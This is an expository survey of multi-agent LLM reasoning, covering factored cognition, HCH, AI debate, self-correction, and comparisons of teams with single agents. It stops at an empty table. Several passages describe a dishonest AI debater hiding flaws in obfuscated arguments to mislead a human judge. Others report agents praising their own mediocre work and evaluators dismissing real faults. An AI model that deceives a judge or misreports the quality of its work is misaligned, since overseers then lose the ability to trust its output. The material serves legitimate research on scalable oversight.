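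Santos then replaced one decision in each case with a false one in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most in the teams that divided the work most finely. An agent that sees only another agent's conclusion has little to check it against.

### What catalogues of failures record

Cemri and colleagues collected failed runs and sorted what went wrong into fourteen kinds of failure under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Misalignment includes drifting off the task and ignoring what another agent has sent. Rong He reports that it appears in 53.3 per cent of the 1,642 runs in their data, and that failures under the other two headings are about as common. Many runs have several faults, so these figures don't show how often a bad handoff alone caused a failure.

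Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates in which AI agents exchanged views over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9 per cent of them, the agents failed to recover from or correct a mistake. This is partly true by definition, since a debate that corrects all its mistakes does not end in a wrong answer. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 per cent of the debates in both groups, but the agents kept to a wrong view of the question in 60 per cent of the failed debates and only 8 per cent of the successful ones.

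These agents discussed a question together, so the results may not apply to teams that pass work from one agent to the next. But the results suggest that missing information matters more than the number of agents. On questions that required facts from several documents, letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

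## Can people who each see only a fragment of a problem solve it together?

The teams in the last section lost information because someone left it out of a message. Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately showing each worker only a small part of the problem. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each works briefly on one small piece and doesn't know what the piece is for.

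*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up facts and do calculations but can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose that person can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every assistant can call on 100 more, and each of those on another 100, together they can do about 250,000 hours of work, more than a century of full-time labour, without anyone thinking for more than 15 minutes.

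Arithmetic divides easily in this way. A worker who has to multiply 36 by 52 can ask one assistant for 30 × 52, another for 6 × 52 and a third for the sum. The hypothesis is that much harder thinking can be divided the same way.

### Why safety researchers hoped it would work

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding good answers, regardless of the reasoning that produced them. A system trained this way may learn to give answers that merely look good to the people who judge it. If its reasoning consisted entirely of small steps that a person could check, a bad answer could arise only through a series of steps that people had accepted. Such a series can still go wrong, but a checker could search its steps for the error.

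Small steps can also serve as training data. Ought argues that the only concrete way to teach a machine to deliberate is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could then imitate those actions and gradually replace the workers. This is a central part of iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the amplification stage, a person or model answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model. In the distillation stage, developers train a new model to give the whole tree's answers directly. Copies of the new model then replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats. The scheme works only if a tree can answer questions that its members can't and errors don't grow with each cycle.

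### HCH

In 2016 Christiano described an idealised tree of this kind. In his thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each copy receives a question, works on it for a limited time, asks whatever sub-questions seem useful and returns an answer.

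Christiano meant HCH as a precise definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help. Nobody could build it, but an AI system might approximate it by predicting Hugh's answers. Christiano did not know how capable such a system would be. It could be no more capable than the predictor inside it, and he guessed that it would probably be less capable. He also thought that a more guarded Hugh would make the system more likely to reflect Hugh's interests, but less capable.

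If the copies could exchange only short messages, they couldn't discuss a book, because it wouldn't fit in a question. Ought's designs therefore let workers pass pointers, references to a long document or an earlier answer that the recipient can open when needed. In a richer version of HCH, a worker can also ask the same copy further questions, or refer one copy to another that already knows something relevant. Pointers make a whole drug file available to everyone in the tree, but each worker still has time to read only a little of it and has to know which page to open.

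### Keeping errors from growing

Mistakes add up in a tree as they do in a chain of steps. A result that depends on ten sub-answers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, is wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. The next model, if trained on such results, would start the next cycle with a higher error rate.

Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, replaces each agent with a committee of three. The three agents discuss the question, and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the committee picks at random among those with the most votes.

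Suppose a committee has three agents, each of which is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are wrong together in only about 0.03 per cent of cases. When exactly one is wrong, the other two can outvote it if they recognise each other's proposals as good. If they always do, the committee's error rate is about 0.03 per cent, and a result that depends on ten such committees is wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time. This is below the original 1 per cent, so errors shrink from cycle to cycle. But if each agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the committee's error rate is about 0.7 per cent and the combined result is wrong about 7 per cent of the time, so errors grow. If the agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the committee is no more reliable than one agent.

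Recognising a good answer is harder here than in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where correct answers matched exactly. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among them at random. Unless agents with different good answers can agree that both are good, no vote will bring the error rate below 1 per cent. Tasks with several stages are also difficult because three agents may each propose a sensible first step towards a different plan, and once the committee has chosen one, only the agent who proposed it knows how to continue. The agents therefore have to work out a plan that any of them could follow. They also need to be about equally able, because a bad agent that was much cleverer than the others might win their votes. As with any vote, the committee makes a wrong answer more likely on questions that most agents get wrong.

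### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested factored cognition with human workers. In an experiment called relay programming, players tried to solve mathematical puzzles by writing code, and each had about ten minutes before passing their notes to the next. One puzzle of this type is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. For example, the digits of 345³, or 41,063,625, can make three.

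One participant said the notes were mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone in a single turn. This evidence is second-hand, and the experiment tested only one way to organise the work. The players worked in sequence, so nobody could give another player a sub-question and use the answer, and a ten-minute turn left little time to think after reading the notes. Longer turns or a practised routine might have helped.

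Ought (2020) ran a more careful test, using arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of sub-claims, each supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine it. Each participant saw just one step of an argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

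There were 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, averaging about four steps each. People who saw a claim with no argument could not tell whether it was true. Judging the arguments step by step worked better. Under the most favourable scoring rule, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed, so 69 per cent of the verdicts were right, compared with 51 per cent if every claim had been rejected.

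Ought chose that scoring rule after seeing the results. A rule has to specify how to combine the judgments of one step and how high the combined figure must be, and small changes to either made a large difference:

| A step passes if | Share of passing claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest estimate is above 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
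| The 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The median estimate is above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The results were this brittle because participants disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50 per cent even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Relying on the most sceptical judge therefore worked best for rejecting false claims.

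Ought also looked at why particular arguments had fooled people. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review would learn that one of them was a college graduate, but the relevant remarks were scattered and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of its politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic view of history. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the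 nine false claims that passed under the table's middle rule.

True claims failed for similar reasons. One review made its approval clear over a long paragraph about a decent woman's bad week, but no single sentence there would convince a stranger that the critic liked the film. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals that could not only quote the text but also explain a flaw. Those changes might have helped, particularly with the missing evidence. But an Ebert review fits on a page, and the experts whose verdicts served as the right answers had read the whole review.

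### Splitting questions among copies of a language model

Ought went on to release software in 2022 for combining many calls to a language model. By then models could do the workers' job, and *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested them in that role. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because it used an early model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

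The experiment compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered sub-questions, still in one context. In factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that did not include the original question.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, as it should if the model was relying on that reasoning. In another, they added something that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a suggestion from the user, and measured how much accuracy fell.

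| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost to a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Just splitting the question made the model rely more on its written reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it left the model more vulnerable to misleading cues than ordinary chain of thought did. Only separate contexts protected the model, presumably because an agent that never sees the user's suggestion can't be swayed by it. Such an agent also can't use anything helpful in the original question, which probably explains much of the four-point loss in accuracy. In the experiments by Bu and colleagues described in the previous section, small models released since then still lost accuracy when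 later agents couldn't see the problem.

### Knowing what to ask

Workers in a tree can only answer questions that someone thinks to ask. The most common objection to factored cognition is that, for many hard problems, finding the right questions is most of the work. The lone drug reviewer asked whether her four patients were taking something that blocked a liver enzyme. A worker with ten minutes and the right page could have answered that, but the reviewer could not have asked it until she had noticed the injuries and read the laboratory report.

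Critics point out that companies have strong reasons to divide mental work well and often fail to do so. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who is also a lawyer will usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Engineering teams build things that no member could build alone, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other, since the best answer to a problem with a laser may be to change the software. A hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time on a project can't replace ten who understand most of it.

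Defenders reply that HCH has advantages over a company. Its members are copies of one person, so they have the same aims and no careers to protect. They can work out a good procedure once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee. A worker who doesn't know how to divide a question can also ask other workers for the best approach and then ask them to carry it out. This would help with problems that resemble familiar ones. On a new problem, though, choosing the approach may be about as hard as finding the answer, and the workers who choose it know no more about the problem than the one who asked.

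Making the tree larger doesn't clearly solve this, and it adds a risk. Suppose one answer in a million is false but so persuasive that everyone who reads it passes it on. A tree with a hundred million members would contain about a hundred such answers, all moving towards the top, even if every member were honest.

### An hour each or a hundred years

One limit of HCH is that it has fewer chances to change direction than one person who works on the same problem for a hundred years. That person also breaks the problem into questions and answers them one at a time. If each member of the HCH tree has an hour, they might have time to ask sixty questions, although each answer could draw on thousands of hours of other people's work. The person working alone has to work out every answer, but can ask millions of questions, each informed by all the earlier answers.

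In a toy model, the comparison depends on how much each answer adds to the asker's understanding. Suppose people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so that each answer increases their understanding by a fixed fraction c. After t questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)^t. If c is 1 per cent, sixty questions multiply it by 1.8 and a thousand questions by about 21,000. If each of the tree's answers instead increased understanding by 20 per cent, sixty of them would multiply it by about 56,000. The tree could therefore keep up for a long time if expert answers were very useful to people who barely understood the problem, but often they are not. For example, a perfect account of liver enzymes is of little use to a reviewer who has no reason to suspect the liver.

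The lone thinker can also do things that are hard to put into messages. In a century, they can learn a skill from thousands of examples, as mathematicians learn to sense which approach will work. They can also discover that a side issue matters more than the original question, or that the question made no sense. In the tree, the worker who finds the side issue may not know that it matters, and the worker who would know receives only the answer to their own question.

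*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises this problem with a story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. The puzzle in the story concerns a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered in order from 1, where the numbers before one house add up to the same total as the numbers after it. The task is to find that house and the length of the street, and the answer is house 204 on a street of 288. A tree could find this easily by giving each possible street length to a different worker. Ramanujan instead replied at once with a continued fraction, a number written as fractions nested inside fractions, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He could not have explained in a few short messages how to have such an idea.

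One reply is that the workers could act as the parts of a computer, each carrying out one simple instruction, so the tree could in principle run any program, including one that learns from examples as Ramanujan did. But the workers would still have to find that program, and if they did, none of them would understand the purpose of the instructions they carried out. Their approval of each step would then give little reason to trust the result.

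### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Checking every part of a huge tree would take too much work, so researchers looked for ways to check only a few parts. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. When they disagree about a claim, one breaks it into smaller claims and the other challenges one of those. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle, so the judge sees only one path through the argument. This works if an honest debater can always find the faulty branch.

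Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried this with human debaters and judges and found that it often fails. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest example concerns a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two and makes the same argument. Repeated guessing usually leads to a range that contains no factors, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

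In this example, a judge could probably learn to distrust the dishonest argument, since the honest debater can explain that searching for factors is hard and the quick test is not. Barnes and Christiano were more worried because they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the answer and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so it can't reveal them to the judge.

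Honest arguments can look the same. One physics argument had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out, and a mistake in almost any claim might have undermined the conclusion. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single fatal flaw, checking 20 steps at random finds the flaw only 2 per cent of the time. If it takes 100 bad steps to overturn the conclusion, and the argument has that many, the same 20 checks find at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and they doubt that many important decisions are supported by such arguments.

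Debaters can't always avoid the problem by writing everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation, while the version a person could judge is too long to produce. Similarly, human experts can be justifiably confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed reply, which changes what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the end, a human judges the last claim. The prover's reward grows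 with the size of the estimator's error, but only if the prover was right about whether the probability was too high or too low.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of the prover's ten sub-claims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each one a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01 at most, and the prover gets very little reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, even against more elaborate deceptions, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier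 preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, when each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies favour it. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, were always flawed, each would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the conclusion would always be wrong, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead required twelve separate claims to all be true, ρ would be 12.

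The value of ρ matters because the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument has d levels. With five levels, that is about one part in 4,000 for a ρ of 4 and one part in three million for a ρ of 12. The estimator's probabilities must be more precise than that to make lying less rewarding than honesty, and the computation in the proof grows with the square of the precision. The computation also grows about eightfold for every extra sub-claim in a step. These are upper limits, and a practical system might need much less, but the guarantee is feasible only for arguments that divide into a few sub-claims at a time and don't depend heavily on any of them.

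The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, because it can't distinguish between them. This stops a dishonest prover from winning with the kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano described, but an honest prover with a long and delicate argument also loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail and argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgments. An honest prover can sometimes avoid the problem by finding a different argument for the same conclusion, supported by several independent pieces of evidence, but some true conclusions may have no such argument. For example, List's space shuttle needs every component to work, so evidence that most of them work is not enough.

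## How well can a single agent check its own reasoning?

In a debate, an opponent looks for flaws in an argument. An agent working alone can look for them by answering the question again and averaging the two answers, by criticising and revising its answer, or by arguing several sides of the question within one line of thought.

### Averaging two guesses from one mind

Averaging two numerical guesses helps when one is too high and the other too low, because the errors partly cancel. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether one person can supply both guesses, using questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. When people guessed again immediately, averaging their two guesses gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of averaging with someone else's guess. When they guessed again three weeks later, it gave roughly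 a third, probably because the first guess had less influence on the second.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, looked for a way to make a second guess more useful without the wait. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. One group then guessed again. The other group had to assume that each first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and guess again on that basis. Herzog and Hertwig call this dialectical bootstrapping.

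| First guess averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs of guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's dialectical guess | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

Arguing against oneself therefore improved accuracy a little over half as much as asking someone else did. It made 72 per cent of the people who tried it more accurate and 24 per cent less accurate.

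Averaging in a second guess can help even when it is worse than the first. If an event happened in 1800 and the first guess was 1830, the average is closer to the truth than the first guess whenever the second falls between 1710 and 1830. The second guess here can be almost three times as far off as the first, provided it errs in the opposite direction.

Critics have argued that these figures overstate the effect of the dialectical instructions. Herzog and Hertwig took each person's median improvement over the 40 questions, which is zero for anyone who repeated their first guess on more than half of them. People who had to look for mistakes repeated their first guess less often. The critics found no difference between the two groups on measures that repeated guesses do not affect.

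Averaging also works only for numbers. The drug reviewer could average two estimates of the drug's peak level in the blood, but not two explanations of the liver injuries.

### When revising makes an answer worse

For language models, the closest equivalent to guessing again is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model works through the same question many times from the beginning, and the most common final answer is chosen. This raised one large model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by nearly 18 percentage points. Self-consistency is a form of redundancy, so it has the same limits as other forms of voting.

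A model can instead reread its answer and revise it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes made their answers worse.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question, then saw its answer again with an instruction to reconsider. Suppose that a share a of the first answers is right, that revision corrects a share R of the wrong answers, and that it spoils a share H of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

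(1 − a)R − aH

Revision helps only if the agent's initial accuracy, a, is below R/(R + H), where R is the fraction of its wrong answers that revision corrects and H is the fraction of its right answers that revision spoils. An agent that is usually right has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
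|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with so many right answers. If a model corrected and spoiled answers at the smaller model's rates, revision would lower its accuracy whenever more than 65 per cent of its first answers were right. The smaller model's starting score is unusually low for that test, so its first answers probably involved little reasoning. Part of its gain may come from having a second chance to reason.

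Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test that Zhang tried. On the reading test, Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least.

An agent would do better to revise only the answers that revision is likely to improve. Zhang trained programs to identify these from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading test from 80.8 to 86.0 per cent, whereas revising every answer lowered it to 72.3 per cent. But for another model, on a causal reasoning test, the program blocked revisions that would have added 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

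Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li that found weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper.

### Models trained to reason at length

Many newer models produce long working before they answer because their developers rewarded correct results in training. The working often includes remarks such as "wait" and passages that recheck an earlier step. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this rechecking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 pieces of working from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of mathematics problems, and marked every point where the model reached a possible answer.

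More than 90 per cent of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of these passages corrected a wrong answer. The reasoning after the first answer used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures understate how much the models correct themselves. A model that already has the right answer should confirm it, and the figures don't count errors that a model notices and goes back to correct before reaching any answer. Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on worked examples with different amounts of rechecking. Models trained on examples with six possible answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on examples with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Long reasoning seems to help mostly before a model has settled on an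 answer.

Training can also improve the check itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that when a model wrote a proof and judged it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even if a separate checking model could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate assessment as well as good proofs, with the quality of the proof counting for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof could earn up to 0.24 for rating it worthless, but nothing if it rated the proof perfect.

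The trained model then revised each proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gave its own proof full marks. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs improved substantially with more revisions, and those that the model rated highest were better than average. However, the proofs were scored by a checking model that Shao and colleagues had also used to train the prover, so the two may miss the same errors. Human experts confirmed that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, but that result came from a much larger search, which started from 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times.

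### A conversation within one context

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models reason better because their working resembles a conversation between people with different views. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, and used another AI to label the working. After adjusting for the length of the working, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective. In one chemistry problem, the labelling model identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions.

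To test whether this style causes better reasoning, they looked inside a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed the pattern instead.

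Training experiments with small models supported the same conclusion. A model started questioning itself when it was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting, without any examples of dialogue. Models trained first on example dialogues also improved faster than those trained first on monologues.

The evidence that this style helps is stronger than the evidence for a society of separate perspectives. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model verify its work and backtrack more often, so the benefit may come from this checking, and the conversational tone may be only a by-product. The labelling model estimated the number of speakers in transcripts of real debates well, but an AI asked to find separate speakers may also find them in text that has only one.

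If Kim and colleagues are right, a single agent already gets some of the benefits of a debate, so the test for a team of debaters should be whether it outperforms a model that argues with itself. The perspectives inside one model share its training, evidence and earlier reasoning, including any false starts. Separate agents can have different training and evidence, and can work without seeing each other's reasoning.

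### When a mistake shapes the check

Suppose the drug reviewer misreads the laboratory work on the first morning and wrongly notes that the kidneys clear the drug. When she later checks her conclusion, she looks up the patients with kidney disease, finds that they did well and becomes more confident. Her check is careful, but her original mistake led her to check the wrong patients.

Language models have the same problem, because each new token depends on the text before it. *Re²* (2026) found that wrong chains of reasoning were noticeably longer than correct ones, since many extended or patched a flawed beginning. To fix this, the study trained the model to abandon an attempt and start again, after which correct and wrong attempts were similar in length. This helps only if the model can detect that an attempt is going badly. Early in training, it relied on crude signs, such as having almost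 filled its context window.

Telling a model that its reasoning contains an error may not be enough either. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts into models' reasoning to signal an early mistake. When a model had moved on to a later solution, 64.2 per cent of its responses were "fake corrections", in the study's term, and in another 31.1 per cent it refused to correct the mistake. Genuine corrections were much more common during the first solution.

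### Review by the same model in a fresh context

People may need weeks to forget a first guess, but a language model can discard its context at once. A new run of the model can then review the finished work without seeing how the first run produced it. The new run counts as a second agent, but it is the easiest kind to add.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software faults and rate how correct each fix was, then used automated tests to see which fixes worked. In a new context, the models rated a working fix above a broken one about 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 92 per cent when they gave the rating in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89 per cent when they gave it in the same response as the fix, mainly because they rated broken fixes too highly. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5 that the conversation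 presented as Claude's own, it still ranked 99 per cent of pairs correctly, so the layout of the conversation alone does not explain the drop.

A smaller experiment found less benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported errors that matched a planted one |
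|---|---|---|
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, the fresh review of the finished work clearly beat a second review in the original session. Its lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance. Song first reported a clear advantage there too, but later excluded one of the original session's three runs because its records might not have been the model's unedited output. The errors were also planted and did not come from the model's own reasoning, so the experiment did not test the case in which a fresh context should help most.

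An engineer at Anthropic describes a similar problem in building whole applications with Claude. Agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was lenient too, and sometimes found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant. Still, it was far easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the original agent critical of its own work. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the evaluator became unnecessary for many tasks, though it still helped with those at the edge of the model's ability. These observations come from a few projects, not a controlled comparison.

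Starting afresh also discards what the agent has learned. Rethlas, a system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), avoids this by separating proof writing from checking. The agent that writes proofs keeps its context, so partial progress and dead ends carry over to the next attempt. Each proof goes to a checker with a new context, which receives only the proof and its references.

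A new context can't remove habits that come from the model's training. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models.

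## Does a team do better than one agent given the same resources?

Comparing a team with a single agent is fair only if both get the same budget. Studies that try to hold the budget fixed have given conflicting results.

### The argument for a single agent

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that an ideal single agent should do at least as well as any team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that reach the agent who gives the team's answer. If the team computes M from C alone, then

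I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality, the principle that also limits von Neumann's switches and Aksu's checkers. In the drug review, the three reports came entirely from the file, so they could not tell the chair anything about the drug that the file did not contain. They could leave things out, and they left out the antifungal.

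An agent with more information might still use it badly, so Tran and Kiela also prove that the best error rate a single agent with all the information can achieve is no higher than the best a team can achieve. Suppose a chair uses some rule to turn three specialists' reports into a verdict. A reviewer with the whole file could write the same three reports herself and apply the chair's rule to them alone. If chance affects what the specialists write, she can draw at random with the same probabilities. She would then be right exactly as often as the team. She could also choose a rule that uses the whole file, which may let her do better.

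### What the argument leaves out

The proof compares the best possible rules, which real agents don't always find or follow. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a model may not make full use of a long context. If only a degraded version of C influences a single agent's reasoning, the inequality no longer shows that the agent should match the team, whose messages might preserve facts that the single agent overlooks.

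How much a long context hurts depends on what counts as a failure. Besides their ledger test, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The model got the number wrong 5.5 per cent of the time without the extra text and 6.0 per cent of the time with the longest passage. But the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent. A program that looked for that line would have rejected a quarter of the responses, even though a person reading them would have noticed little decline.

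The argument also depends on the team gathering no new evidence. If one member runs a laboratory test or searches the web, its message can contain information that was not in C. A single agent with the same tools could do the same, so new evidence gives a team an advantage only if the team can collect more within the same time or budget.

For hard reasoning, the most serious gap is that the inequality accounts for information but not computation. A large number completely determines its prime factors, so by this measure a message naming one of them adds nothing for someone who already has the number. Yet the message might save years of computing. The inequality cannot show whether 10,000 tokens are better used on one long attempt or ten short ones, because the question contains the same information either way.

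A single agent could imitate the team by doing each member's work in turn and clearing its context after each one. This would use the same number of tokens but take longer.

### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Newer models have since outperformed all of these. The single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens on one attempt, while the members of each team had to split the same budget.

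In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, and workers took them in turn. In another team, workers handled separate sub-tasks in parallel. A third team had two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose among the answers. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both sets of questions.

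| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Parallel sub-tasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
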